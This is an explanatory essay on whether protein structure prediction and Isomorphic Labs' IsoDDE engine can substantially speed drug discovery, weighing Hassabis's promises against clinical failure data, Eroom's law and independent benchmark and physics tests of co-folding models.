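# Skepticism that protein structure prediction speeds drug discovery, and what it means for Isomorphic Labs

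## How drugs are developed and what Isomorphic Labs has promised

Isomorphic Labs, a London company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses AI to design drugs. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, says this can cut the time it takes to discover a new drug from years to months or even weeks. The company grew out of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Skeptics, including the medicinal chemist and blogger Derek Lowe, reply that a missing protein shape rarely holds a drug back. They say most drugs that fail do so when tested in people, because the biological idea behind them was wrong or they were toxic.

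### From target to approval

A new medicine typically takes over a decade and more than $2 billion to reach the market, according to *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A protein structure is useful for only part of that time.

A company developing a drug for a form of lung cancer begins by choosing a target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug will act on. It bases this choice on biological evidence. For example, many patients' tumors might carry the same mutation in one enzyme, and tumor cells in a dish might stop dividing when researchers switch that enzyme off. Researchers can also use the enzyme's structure to check for a pocket where a small molecule might bind, which would be a good reason to prefer it to a smooth-surfaced protein, but the structure can't show whether blocking the enzyme will help a patient.

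Chemists then look for ligands, molecules that bind to the target. Robots can test several hundred thousand compounds against the purified enzyme without anyone knowing its structure. If the structure is known, a computer can instead try millions of virtual compounds in the pocket, so that chemists buy or make only the ones that seem to fit. Either way, the first ligands tend to bind weakly or to bind to a dozen other proteins as well.

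Improving these compounds takes longer than finding them. Chemists design a variant, make it, test it and design the next, often through hundreds or thousands of compounds. A structure is most useful at this stage. It shows how the ligand sits in its pocket, where an extra atom would fill a gap and where it would collide with the protein. This helps chemists see which changes might raise the binding affinity, which is how tightly the ligand binds to its target. But they also have to get the ADMET properties right, which are how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the drug, and how toxic it is. The target's structure is little help with these. Structures of other proteins, such as the liver enzymes that break drugs down, help somewhat, but chemists still learn most of this by experiment. A change that fixes one property often spoils another. Miles Congreve, Isomorphic's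 chief scientific officer, compares the traditional process to "Whac-a-Mole", Lichtenberg reports.

Once a molecule is good enough on all these counts to prepare for human trials, it becomes a candidate and discovery ends. The molecule no longer changes after this point, so knowing a protein's structure can't help improve it. Toxicologists give the candidate to animals, normally one rodent species and one other, to find out which doses do harm and where human dosing can safely start. If regulators agree, Phase 1 tests mainly safety and dose in a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, though cancer trials usually enroll patients. In Phase 2, researchers look for the first evidence of efficacy, meaning that the drug improves the disease, in perhaps a hundred to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. Much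 of the time in these trials is spent waiting, because hospitals have to find and enroll patients, and a cancer trial may have to run until enough of them have relapsed or died for a meaningful comparison.

The durations below are rounded industry norms, and individual programs stray a long way from them.

| Stage | Typical time | Use of a protein structure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and checking a target | 1–2 years | Slight: can reveal a usable pocket |
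| Finding the first ligands | About 1 year | Large, if chemists search by computer |
| Improving a ligand into a candidate | 2–4 years | Large for binding, small for ADMET |
| Animal safety tests | About 1 year | Very little |
| Phase 1 | 1–2 years | None directly |
| Phase 2 | 2–3 years | None directly |
| Phase 3 | 2–4 years | None directly |
| Regulators' review | About 1 year | None |

Discovery, the first three rows, takes four to seven years in total, and the remaining stages take seven to eleven. So a company that could produce a flawless candidate over a weekend would still be about seven years from selling it, unless the trials themselves went faster. In Lichtenberg's account, Fiona Marshall, president of biomedical research at Novartis, similarly suggests that AI could eventually take five years off discovery, but that no algorithm can bypass human safety trials.

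Five years would still be a big saving. A better design method might also produce molecules that are less likely to fail once they reach patients. Isomorphic and its skeptics disagree mainly about how much less likely.

### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2020, takes the sequence of amino acids and predicts where the atoms end up. It relies partly on comparing the sequence with those of related proteins in other species. Positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein, and a neural network trained on known structures uses many such hints to build a three-dimensional model. Working out one structure in the laboratory could take years. DeepMind's system predicted 200 million in one year, according to CBS News' *What's next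 in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, an article on a *60 Minutes* interview with Hassabis from April 2025.

AlphaFold 2 is limited for drug design because it models the protein without the drug, and pockets often change shape when a ligand enters. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic released together in May 2024, predicts the structure of a protein together with DNA, RNA or a small molecule, so a chemist can see how a possible drug might lie in the pocket before anyone has made it. But a ligand's position is not enough to tell how tightly it binds, since two ligands can occupy nearly the same position in the same pocket and differ a thousandfold in binding affinity.

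Isomorphic Labs agrees with the skeptics on the narrow point that structures alone don't make drugs. Hassabis has said in an interview that a protein's structure is only one part of drug discovery, and that he set up Isomorphic to work on the chemistry. The company's current system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), is a private set of prediction and design models that estimates binding affinity as well as structure. When the company described IsoDDE in February 2026, it wrote of new capabilities to "bridge the gap between structure prediction and real-world drug discovery".

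### The promises, and which stages they cover

In the November 2021 announcement that launched Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis said that AI methods could "massively accelerate the drug discovery process" (Isomorphic Labs, 2021). He gave no figure or deadline. His promise was about discovery, although he named finding cures for devastating diseases as the ultimate aim.

In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said Isomorphic was working on shortening discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months" (Bloomberg Law, *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*, 2025). In the *60 Minutes* interview that April, he said it takes on average "10 years and billions of dollars to design just one drug", and that AI could maybe reduce the time to months or even weeks.

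The ten years and billions of dollars in these comparisons roughly cover the whole process of bringing a drug to market, including clinical trials. Design is only part of that process, and the trials that follow can't be shortened to weeks. Hassabis probably means discovery alone, which takes about four to seven years. The saving would still be enormous, but only around half of what the comparisons suggest.

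In September 2025 he told Bloomberg Television that he would like to see discovery take months instead of years "in the next couple of years" (Bloomberg Law, *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months*, 2025). That points to late 2027, though "I'd like to see" is more a hope than a commitment. Early in 2026 he said that moving discovery from the laboratory bench into computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient" (Fortune, 2026). This would be hard to check, because efficiency might mean time, money or the number of compounds that chemists have to make. If it means time, five years of discovery would become about two days.

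Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, has since claimed that IsoDDE can search the space of possible drug molecules in days, where traditional methods need years. He wrote this in a post marking the company's fifth anniversary, according to *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！* (2026), an excited article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Even if true, the claim covers only the second and third rows of the table, and leaves out the choice of target and everything that happens after a candidate exists.

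Other promises go beyond discovery. In *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI* (Nolan, 2025), Colin Murdoch, Jaderberg's predecessor as president, said the company was trying to make drug programs faster and cheaper and also to "really improve the chance that we can be successful". He wanted researchers eventually to have complete conviction that a drug would work in human trials, and hoped one day to click a button and get a drug design for a given disease. Improving the chance of success is a much stronger promise than any about speed. To keep it, Isomorphic would have to predict what a drug does in a sick person, which a model of a ligand in a protein pocket doesn't do.

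Isomorphic's broadest promise is to "solve all disease". Hassabis said in the *60 Minutes* interview that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. In a May 2026 funding announcement (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), he called solving all disease the company's mission, and the phrase "Here to solve all disease" appears on its technology page. Jaderberg gave a more practical account in *The Quest to 'Solve All Diseases' with AI*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, which later invested in Isomorphic. He described a general engine that the company could apply repeatedly across disease areas, rather than a drug for one target.

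The promise seems a reasonable description of what the engineers are building, but its date is hard to reconcile with the table above. At the usual pace, a drug has to start animal safety tests by about 2028 to reach the market by 2035, and the world would need one for every disease. Lichtenberg writes that Hassabis envisions a longer-term answer, a "virtual cell" that would predict a treatment's effects before any patient receives it. Such a model would address the biology as well as the chemistry.

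### First trials, money and partners

The company's timetable for human trials has slipped once. At Davos in January 2025, Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year, and added, "That's the plan." In July, Murdoch told Nolan that Isomorphic was hiring for trials and "getting very close". No trial had begun by the end of the year. Back at Davos on January 20, 2026, Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

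Isomorphic Labs had not yet put a drug candidate into a clinical trial by November 17, 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). In its funding release that day, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, and Hassabis spoke of driving the first programs "towards clinical trials". MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed which candidate would go first, when dosing might begin or the data behind its preclinical results. No report of a first dose had appeared by late November.

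A one-year delay is ordinary in this industry, so even a skeptic might not read much into it. As the table shows, a typical program needs roughly five to eight years to get from choosing a target to its first human trial. Isomorphic turned five in 2026, but it spent some of that time hiring people and building models, so its individual programs are younger than the company, perhaps much younger. Without their starting dates, nobody outside the company can tell whether they have moved unusually fast.

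Investors have put about $7.7 billion into Isomorphic without waiting to see whether it keeps its promises. The venture firm Thrive Capital led rounds of $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026, and Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led a $5 billion round in November 2026. pharmaphorum puts the company's paper value at an estimated $50 billion, a figure Isomorphic has declined to confirm.

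Drug companies have signed up too, on more cautious terms. Eli Lilly and Novartis came first, in January 2024. They agreed to pay $45 million and $37.5 million upfront, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, and much larger sums if research milestones are met. Together, the upfront payments come to about one percent of what investors have put in. Novartis widened its agreement in February 2025, and Johnson & Johnson joined in January 2026 with a deal that covers several targets and several types of medicine. The newest partner is MSD, known in the United States as Merck. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports that their agreement covers small molecules against a single cancer target. MSD supplies some of its private data and its expertise in drug discovery, and Isomorphic supplies predictions and molecular designs.

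## Why skeptics say protein structure is rarely the bottleneck

The skeptics accept that AlphaFold works. They object to what people infer from it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A protein's structure helps chemists find and improve molecules that bind to it, but it helps little at other stages.
2. Those other stages take up most of the time and money.
3. Most candidates fail in human trials, more often because they don't help patients than because they harm them.
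4. When a drug doesn't help, the usual reason is that its target doesn't drive the disease, and no structure could have shown that.
5. Therefore even perfect structure prediction would shorten development only modestly, and would hardly raise the share of candidates that succeed.

The timings are not very controversial. The skeptics' argument depends mostly on the claim that drugs usually fail because of their target, which is also the hardest part to check.

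### Lowe's version, and two others

In Chemistry World's *Why AlphaFold won't revolutionise drug discovery*, Derek Lowe calls DeepMind's success very impressive but complains that some headlines misunderstood what it had accomplished. In another Chemistry World column, *The law of conservation of data*, he explains why harder problems remain. He argues that AlphaFold found patterns in a huge store of reliable experimental structures, rather than working out protein folding from physics, and that no algorithm can get more out of data than the data contains. Nobody has a comparable store of knowledge about which targets matter in which diseases, and what biologists know is full of gaps, some of which they can't yet see.

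This argument is about existing data, and researchers could collect more. But disease data are harder to pool than protein data. Proteins from distant species often fold alike, so AlphaFold could learn from all of them at once. By contrast, the two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes in human patients, according to Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, the notes to an essay by Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro.

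On the podcast The Chain (2025), Lowe said that a medicinal chemist's easiest questions are which molecule to make next and how to make it. He said it is harder to know how potent or selective a drug needs to be, and harder still to know whether the target is right for the disease. He put the clinical failure rate at about 85% and blamed a lot of it on "picking the wrong damn target in the first place". He also said that "80 something percent" of targets are wrong, which can't be quite right if toxicity accounts for some of the failures.

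Lowe works at Novartis, one of Isomorphic's first partners, though he says he speaks only for himself. Novartis would gain if Isomorphic succeeded, so he has no obvious commercial reason to criticize it.

Philip Ball, writing in Chemistry World soon after DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, agrees that the target often proves to be the wrong one. He also doubts that structures are enough even for designing ligands. Chemists don't know all the rules by which molecules recognize each other, he writes, and proteins move, while a predicted structure is a still picture. Better software could answer these technical objections, as AlphaFold 3 partly does, but it could not answer the objection about targets in the same way.

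Paul Workman, who works on cancer drugs at London's Institute of Cancer Research (ICR), is more positive. In ICR's *Reflecting on DeepMind’s AlphaFold artificial intelligence success* (2021), he writes that having a structure can determine whether a project succeeds, and that structures helped two of his own projects produce drugs that reached clinical trials. Even so, he suggests a saving of perhaps a year or two out of 10 to 15. His view is compatible with Lowe's skepticism, because a structure can be decisive for one project without doing much for the industry's average.

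### Why candidates fail

John Arrowsmith of Thomson Reuters examined 108 Phase 2 failures from 2008 to 2010 and found reported reasons for 87, according to PharmaTimes' *Phase II failures on the rise, CMR analysis finds* (2011). He made a similar count for Phase 3, which is in Koller's notes. In *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2016), Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues followed 640 drugs that entered pivotal trials (those meant to support approval) between 1998 and 2008. By the end of 2015, 344 had failed.

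| Failures | Efficacy | Safety | Commercial or strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2, 2008–2010 (87 projects) | 51% | 19% | 29% |
| Phase 3, 2007–2010 | 66% | 21% | 7% |
| Pivotal trials begun 1998–2008 (344 drugs) | 57% | 17% | 22% |

Efficacy is the leading cause in every row. Its true share may be higher, because companies often give a "strategic" reason when a drug works but not well enough to compete. Lowe made this point about Arrowsmith's figures in a June 2011 column for Contract Pharma.

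But the same figures weaken the claim about wrong targets. Of the 25 projects that companies stopped for strategic reasons, 16 aimed at validated targets, which researchers already had good reason to think mattered, as did 17 of the 21 projects stopped without a reported reason. The target was therefore probably not the problem in 33 of the 108 failures, nearly a third, although some of these drugs were for a different disease from the one in which the target had been validated. Arrowsmith suspected that some of the drugs offered too little advantage over a more advanced rival, and a better molecule might have offered more.

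AstraZeneca's review of its own projects from 2005 to 2010, which Cook and colleagues published in 2014, gives more direct evidence about the biology. According to Bio-IT World's *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (2014), teams said that in 40% of the projects closed for lack of efficacy, they had lacked either a well-validated animal model or clear data linking the target to the disease. This only partly supports Lowe, because a target with weak evidence behind it may still be right, and teams did not report this weakness in the other 60%.

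The 2026 commentary *Six decades of evidence* points out that safety problems accounted for more than half of the project closures in AstraZeneca's review, which complicates the emphasis on efficacy. The figure probably differs from the table partly because a company's own review can include projects that never reached Phase 2. Better design could reduce toxicity caused by a drug binding to the wrong proteins, but a more precise molecule may not help when the toxicity comes from blocking the right protein in healthy tissue.

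The best evidence that biology matters comes from drug programs that got the biology right. In a 2024 study cited in Koller's notes, Minikel and colleagues found that programs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked the target to the disease. AstraZeneca's success rate, from candidate to the end of Phase 3, rose from 4% to 19% after it began checking targets, drug exposure and patient selection more strictly. The cause of that rise is harder to isolate because the company changed several things at once. BioCentury's *AZ turns in a report card for its 5R framework* (2018) also cautioned that the figures covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug.

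### When a better molecule would have helped

A drug can fail on efficacy even if its target is right. Too little of it may reach the diseased tissue, or it may not block the target for long enough. The trial may also be too small, use the wrong dose or enroll the wrong patients.

Companies often can't tell whether a drug failed because its target was wrong or because the drug didn't test the target adequately. Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues reviewed Phase 2 decisions on 44 Pfizer programs in *Can the flow of medicines be improved?* (2012). Most of the failures were for lack of efficacy, but in 43% of cases they couldn't conclude whether the drug had tested its mechanism adequately, so blaming the target in those cases is a guess.

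Cenicriviroc, a drug for liver scarring, blocks two receptors, CCR2 and CCR5. It appeared to reduce scarring in a Phase 2 trial, but its developers stopped the Phase 3 trial for lack of efficacy. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives three possible explanations: the improvement seen under the microscope in Phase 2 may not have predicted the clinical result, that improvement may not have been a lasting effect of the drug, or too little drug may have reached the liver to keep both receptors blocked. Nobody had established what share of these receptors the drug blocked in the liver, so the Phase 3 trial doesn't show whether blocking them can treat scarring.

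This is the weakest point in the skeptics' argument, but the weakness supports the case for AI drug design in general more than the case for structure prediction. Getting a drug into the right tissue is mostly an ADMET problem, so the target's structure can help only indirectly. A molecule that binds more tightly needs a lower concentration to work, and one that binds to fewer other proteins may be safe at a higher dose.

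Chemists have fixed a similar problem before. Poor absorption and related faults caused about 40% of drug failures in 1991 but about 10% by 2000, according to a 2004 study by Kola and Landis cited in Koller's notes. The improvement followed the introduction of early laboratory tests for these properties. Failures from lack of efficacy did not fall in the same way.

### Speed against success rates

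If nothing else changed, faster discovery would shorten only the first part of a process that takes about 13 years. Discovery typically takes about four of those years, according to LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), an industry scientist's post on an investor's blog. Koller's notes use a standard estimate of nine years from candidate to launch.

If AI made discovery ten times faster, discovery would take about five months, and the total would fall from 13 years to 9.4, making the whole process about 1.4 times faster. In general, if a fraction *f* of the time becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. Here *f* is 4/13, so even instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.44 times faster. Going from a tenfold speedup in discovery to the thousandfold one that Hassabis has talked about would save less than five months.

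AI could also remove 12 to 19 of the 108 months between candidate and launch, according to Koller's notes, mainly by speeding up recruitment, site preparation and data handling. If discovery were also ten times faster, the whole process would be 1.5 to 1.7 times faster. These estimates depend on Koller's assumptions about what AI can do, but it is hard to dispute that patients would still have to take the drug and wait to see its effects.

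An increase of ten percentage points in the Phase 2 success rate can yield over 50% more drugs from the same number of Phase 2 trials. PharmaTimes reports that 18% of projects succeeded in Phase 2 in 2008–2009, and that about half of the drugs entering Phase 3 launched. At those rates, 100 candidates entering Phase 2 yield about nine drugs. At the 2006–2007 Phase 2 rate of 28%, they would yield about 14.

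Faster discovery brings a given drug to patients sooner, which matters a great deal to someone who is ill now. A higher success rate produces more drugs from each round of trials, and trials account for most of the cost of drug development.

Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano analyzed the whole process of developing a drug in 2021 and found, according to Szalay's summary in *AI in drug discovery*, that cutting the failure rate generally saves more than cutting costs by the same proportion. Szalay, who works for the AI drug company Turbine, adds that a 20% cut in the failure rate at every step, say from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. The effect is so large because the gains multiply. Raising each step's success rate from 70% to 76% nearly doubles the share of projects that get through eight steps.

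In the earliest stages, however, Szalay says that saving money by running fewer experiments matters more. Structure prediction helps most at these stages, so the analysis gives Isomorphic a good reason to make discovery cheaper, but it doesn't make that the most valuable improvement.

Bender returned to the question in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a perspective written with David Shaywitz, Jack Scannell and others. Shaywitz (2026) reports in *AI in Drug R&D* that they modeled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different stages, and found that improving clinical success, especially around Phase 2, had the greatest effect.

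### Eroom's law and predictive validity

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending halved about every nine years. Scannell named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. The name is "Moore" spelled backward, after Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

The tools of drug discovery improved enormously over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites a review that found the labor needed to work out a protein structure by X-ray crystallography had fallen at least a thousandfold in 50 years. Databases of structures had grown 300-fold in 25 years. Drugs still became more expensive to develop, and this is the closest thing to a historical test of the skeptics' case. It isn't a clean test, because regulators grew stricter and new drugs had to compete with effective older ones.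 Without the better tools, the decline in research productivity might have been worse.

Scannell and Bosley's explanation rests on predictive validity, which is how well a laboratory or animal model's results match what happens in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 means that the model ranks drugs perfectly and 0 means that its ranking is useless. In their mathematical model, each molecule has a score *Y* from the laboratory and a true result *R* in patients. A company takes forward molecules that score above some threshold *y*, and a molecule succeeds if its true result is above another threshold, *r*. The chance that a selected molecule succeeds is then

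P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*).

Screening more molecules lets the company be more selective by setting a higher *y*. Suppose one molecule in 100 would work in patients, and the company takes only the top-scoring one in 10,000. If the correlation is 0.4, the formula gives a selected molecule about a 21% chance of success. Screening ten times as many molecules raises this to 28%, and screening a hundred times as many raises it to 35%. Improving the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 without extra screening also gives 35%.

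If the correlation is only 0.1, a hundredfold increase in screening raises the chance of success from 2.6% to 3.3%, because the company is choosing by a score that only weakly predicts it.

If binding affinity measured in the laboratory is a poor guide to whether patients get better, a program that predicted it perfectly would be an equally poor guide, although it would make screening much cheaper. The measurement correlates better with patient outcomes for well-understood targets, where blocking the protein is known to help, so the extra screening is worthwhile there. The model therefore gives Isomorphic more reason for hope on established targets than on new ones.

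Scannell and Bosley's analysis is limited by its assumption that scores and results follow bell curves, though they often got similar answers with other distributions. Companies also rarely know how well scores from the models they use correlate with results. Scannell and Bosley's suggestion that the average model has become less predictive over the decades is a hypothesis.

By 2026 Scannell had become somewhat more hopeful. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (Lubroth), he says that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010, and that many AI tools are "incredibly useful". But he asks why they should raise productivity when gene sequencing and crystallography didn't. Feeding AI data from poor biological models, he says, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is enthusiastic about companies that start with good human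 data and use AI to get more out of it. Scannell runs a biotech company and advises several AI drug firms.

### More attempts, and who pays for them

Defenders of faster discovery can accept nearly all of this and reply that success rates don't have to rise for companies to produce more drugs. If candidates become cheap, companies can try more of them, and doubling the attempts should double the number of drugs.

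Cheap molecules could also help researchers understand the biology. Workman notes that structures help chemists design probes, molecules that researchers use to find out what a protein does in a disease. A well-made drug is also a better test of its target. If it reaches the tissue and blocks the protein but still doesn't help, researchers at least learn that blocking that protein was the wrong idea, whereas they learned much less from Pfizer's ambiguous failures.

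But candidates still have to go through trials. At the rates PharmaTimes reported, each approved drug requires about 11 candidates to enter Phase 2 and two to enter Phase 3. Doubling the number of new drugs would mean doubling the number of those trials. Moore, Zhang and Anderson (2018) put the median direct cost of a pivotal trial at $19 million, for 59 drugs that US regulators approved in 2015 and 2016. That figure leaves out failed drugs and earlier trials, so it understates the trial costs that Isomorphic, though well funded, would face. Patients are also scarce. Average recruitment time for Phase 3 trials grew from about 13 months in 2008–2011 to about 18 in 2016–2019, according to a study cited in Koller's notes.

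More attempts may not mean more varied ones either. The industry's pipeline nearly doubled between 2015 and 2024, to about 21,000 programs, but about a quarter of its drug–target pairs involved just 37 targets. The number of new targets entering each year fell from around 100 before the pandemic to 30 in 2024. These figures come from the consultancy L.E.K., as cited in Koller's notes. Cheaper discovery could reverse the trend by making it less costly to try an unproven target, but it could equally lead to more drugs for targets that are already popular.

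Isomorphic's investors can pay for some of the extra trials, and its partners will presumably pay for trials of the drugs they take over. Scannell argues that when one step becomes cheap and another stays scarce, the money tends to go to whoever controls the scarce step. In this industry, that is usually the large drug companies, which can afford late-stage trials. If many AI firms could offer them good candidates, those companies might pay less for each one, and Isomorphic would have to fund more of its own trials to keep the profits.

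## What Isomorphic's models add, and how its defenders reply

Isomorphic's defenders reply that the company no longer depends on structure prediction alone. Isomorphic Labs writes in *An engine built for the scale of the problem* that designing a medicine "demands more than structure prediction". Jaderberg told Sequoia Capital in an interview that a transformative drug design engine would probably need about half a dozen breakthroughs the size of AlphaFold.

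This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Isomorphic is selling protein structures. But Lowe's main complaint is that drug projects pick the wrong targets, so it answers him only if the newer models also help choose better ones.

### What goes into IsoDDE and what comes out

IsoDDE takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and the identity of a ligand, and predicts the three-dimensional structure of the pair. To find pockets, it needs only the sequence. It ranks the protein's amino acids by how likely they are to touch a ligand, which takes seconds and works even if nobody has found a ligand yet. Another model estimates how tightly a given ligand binds, without needing a laboratory structure. IsoDDE also predicts how an antibody, a large protein that can itself be a drug, attaches to its target.

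IsoDDE can also generate new molecules. A designer specifies the target, the desired effect on it, and requirements such as solubility, the ability to cross cell membranes and selectivity (binding to the target but not to other proteins). The software proposes molecules, predicts their properties, alters the promising ones and repeats the process before chemists make anything. According to 新智元, there may be around 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, while conventional screening covers 10^5 to 10^9. A program that searches well could therefore find molecules that no screening library contains.

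### The February 2026 tests

Isomorphic Labs published its test results in *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). The figures below come from the summary in Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, and they agree with the ratios in the company's announcement.

| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
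|---|---|---|---|
| Protein with ligand: Runs N' Poses, least familiar group | Correct structures | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Protein with ligand: FoldBench | Correct structures | 76% | AlphaFold 3: 65% |
| Antibody with target: 334 new complexes | Highly accurate structures | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Binding affinity: FEP+ 4 | Correlation with experiment | 0.85 | Physics simulation: 0.78 |
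| Binding affinity: OpenFE | Correlation with experiment | 0.73 | Physics simulation: 0.72 |
| Binding affinity: CASP16 | Correlation with experiment | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Pockets: all types | Precision–recall score | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Pockets: hidden ones only | Precision–recall score | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

Boltz-2 is an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that predicts structure and affinity, and P2Rank is an open program that finds pockets.

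Runs N' Poses is probably the most important of these tests. It groups protein–ligand pairs by their similarity to the structures in the models' training data, and the 50% success rate is for the least similar group. Earlier models did much worse on unfamiliar pairs. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that their accuracy tracked similarity to the training data however the researchers defined success. New drug targets are often unfamiliar, so doubling the success rate in this group is a real advance, though IsoDDE still gets half of these structures wrong.

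The physics simulation in the affinity tests is free-energy perturbation (FEP), which calculates how binding energy changes as one ligand turns into another. On FEP+ 4, IsoDDE's predictions account for about 72% of the variation in measured affinity (0.85 squared), compared with 61% for the simulation. On OpenFE the two are nearly tied. Even a tie would be useful, because FEP needs a good structure of the protein with its ligand and can take many hours of computing per prediction. CASP16 was a blind contest, but it took place in 2024, so Isomorphic probably ran IsoDDE on it after the answers were out.

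Isomorphic's best example of finding a pocket comes from cereblon, a protein that helps cells tag damaged proteins for disposal. For 15 years researchers believed there was only one main way to drug it, through the pocket that thalidomide binds. Then Dippon and colleagues (2026) found by experiment a second pocket, away from the first, that appears only when a ligand opens it. Isomorphic Labs reported that IsoDDE located both pockets from cereblon's sequence alone and, when given the ligands, placed each in the correct pocket to within 0.4 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

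But Isomorphic already knew the answer when it ran this test, and it chose which protein to show. The score of 0.17 for hidden pockets is a better guide to what a chemist could expect. Averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs, only about one in six of the amino acids the model flags belongs to a hidden pocket. That may still be useful if it helps a laboratory decide where to look first.

### Judging a model that outsiders can't run

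Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He was most impressed by the results on unfamiliar molecules, which suggested to him that Isomorphic had done something new. But he added, "we know nothing of the details", and Jaderberg said the company had no plans to reveal them.

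Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to work with drug companies and perhaps use their private structures. Nobody outside Isomorphic can tell how much any such data contributed. Jaderberg said that other versions of IsoDDE, including some for work with partners, use different data sources from the version in the report. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team is still making gains with public data.

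OpenDDE, an open rival that Aureka AI Research released in July 2026, gives Corso some support. It was trained on structures from public sources. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that it predicts structures about as accurately as IsoDDE, although one of the paper's charts still shows a gap on antibodies. OpenDDE doesn't yet predict affinity or design molecules. If others can nearly match Isomorphic's structure predictions within five months, the company's lasting advantage will have to come from affinity prediction and design.

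Affinity results are especially hard for outsiders to judge. Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, argue that IsoDDE's results "cannot be compared with other methods", because Isomorphic gives a cut-off date for its training data but not its contents. This seems right if the aim is to compare algorithms. A drug company that only wants accurate predictions needn't care whether they come from a better algorithm or more data, as long as the answers weren't in the training data.

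Their own model, STORM, uses no three-dimensional structures. It learns from 1.7 million published measurements how changes to a molecule tend to alter its binding, and applies those patterns to other proteins. It still roughly matched Boltz-2 on all three affinity tests in the table and beat it on a fourth, while running more than 100,000 times faster. A model can therefore do well on these tests without representing how a ligand sits in its pocket. IsoDDE scored consistently whether or not the test molecules resembled those in its training data, which counts against the idea that it mostly recalls similar chemistry, but Isomorphic also ran that analysis itself.

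### Whether such models learn physics

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill of the University of Basel tested four models that came before IsoDDE: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They altered the sequence of an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, so that ATP should no longer bind. In one version they replaced every amino acid lining the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest, which removed the main contacts holding ATP in place. All four models still put ATP where it had been. In another version they filled the pocket with bulky amino acids, and the predictions still favored the old site, sometimes with physically impossible overlaps between atoms.

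All four models had trained on that enzyme with ATP. But when the team tried an enzyme and inhibitor that were not in the training data, three of the four again kept the ligand in nearly the same place. The team then tested only AlphaFold 3 on a standard set of 285 protein–ligand pairs, after altering the pockets. In more than half of the cases that the model had originally got right, the ligand didn't move.

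These models have to place the ligand somewhere because they can't output a result of no binding, which is a possible objection to the test. They do output a confidence score, but it was little help. Even among high-confidence predictions, between 42% and 52% kept the ligand in its original position after the researchers had disrupted the binding pocket.

*AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025), the university's summary of the study, quotes Markus Lill as saying that even the most advanced models "only recognize patterns that they have seen before". The study's results were a little more mixed. When the team modified a sugar so that it should no longer fit its pocket, Chai-1 moved it out immediately and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually.

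The study doesn't show that IsoDDE has the same weakness, because Isomorphic announced the model four months later. But the February results don't rule out the weakness. The ligands in Runs N' Poses do bind to their proteins, so a model could score well on it and still place a molecule that doesn't bind neatly into the pocket. Isomorphic could settle the question by running the Basel tests on IsoDDE and publishing the results.

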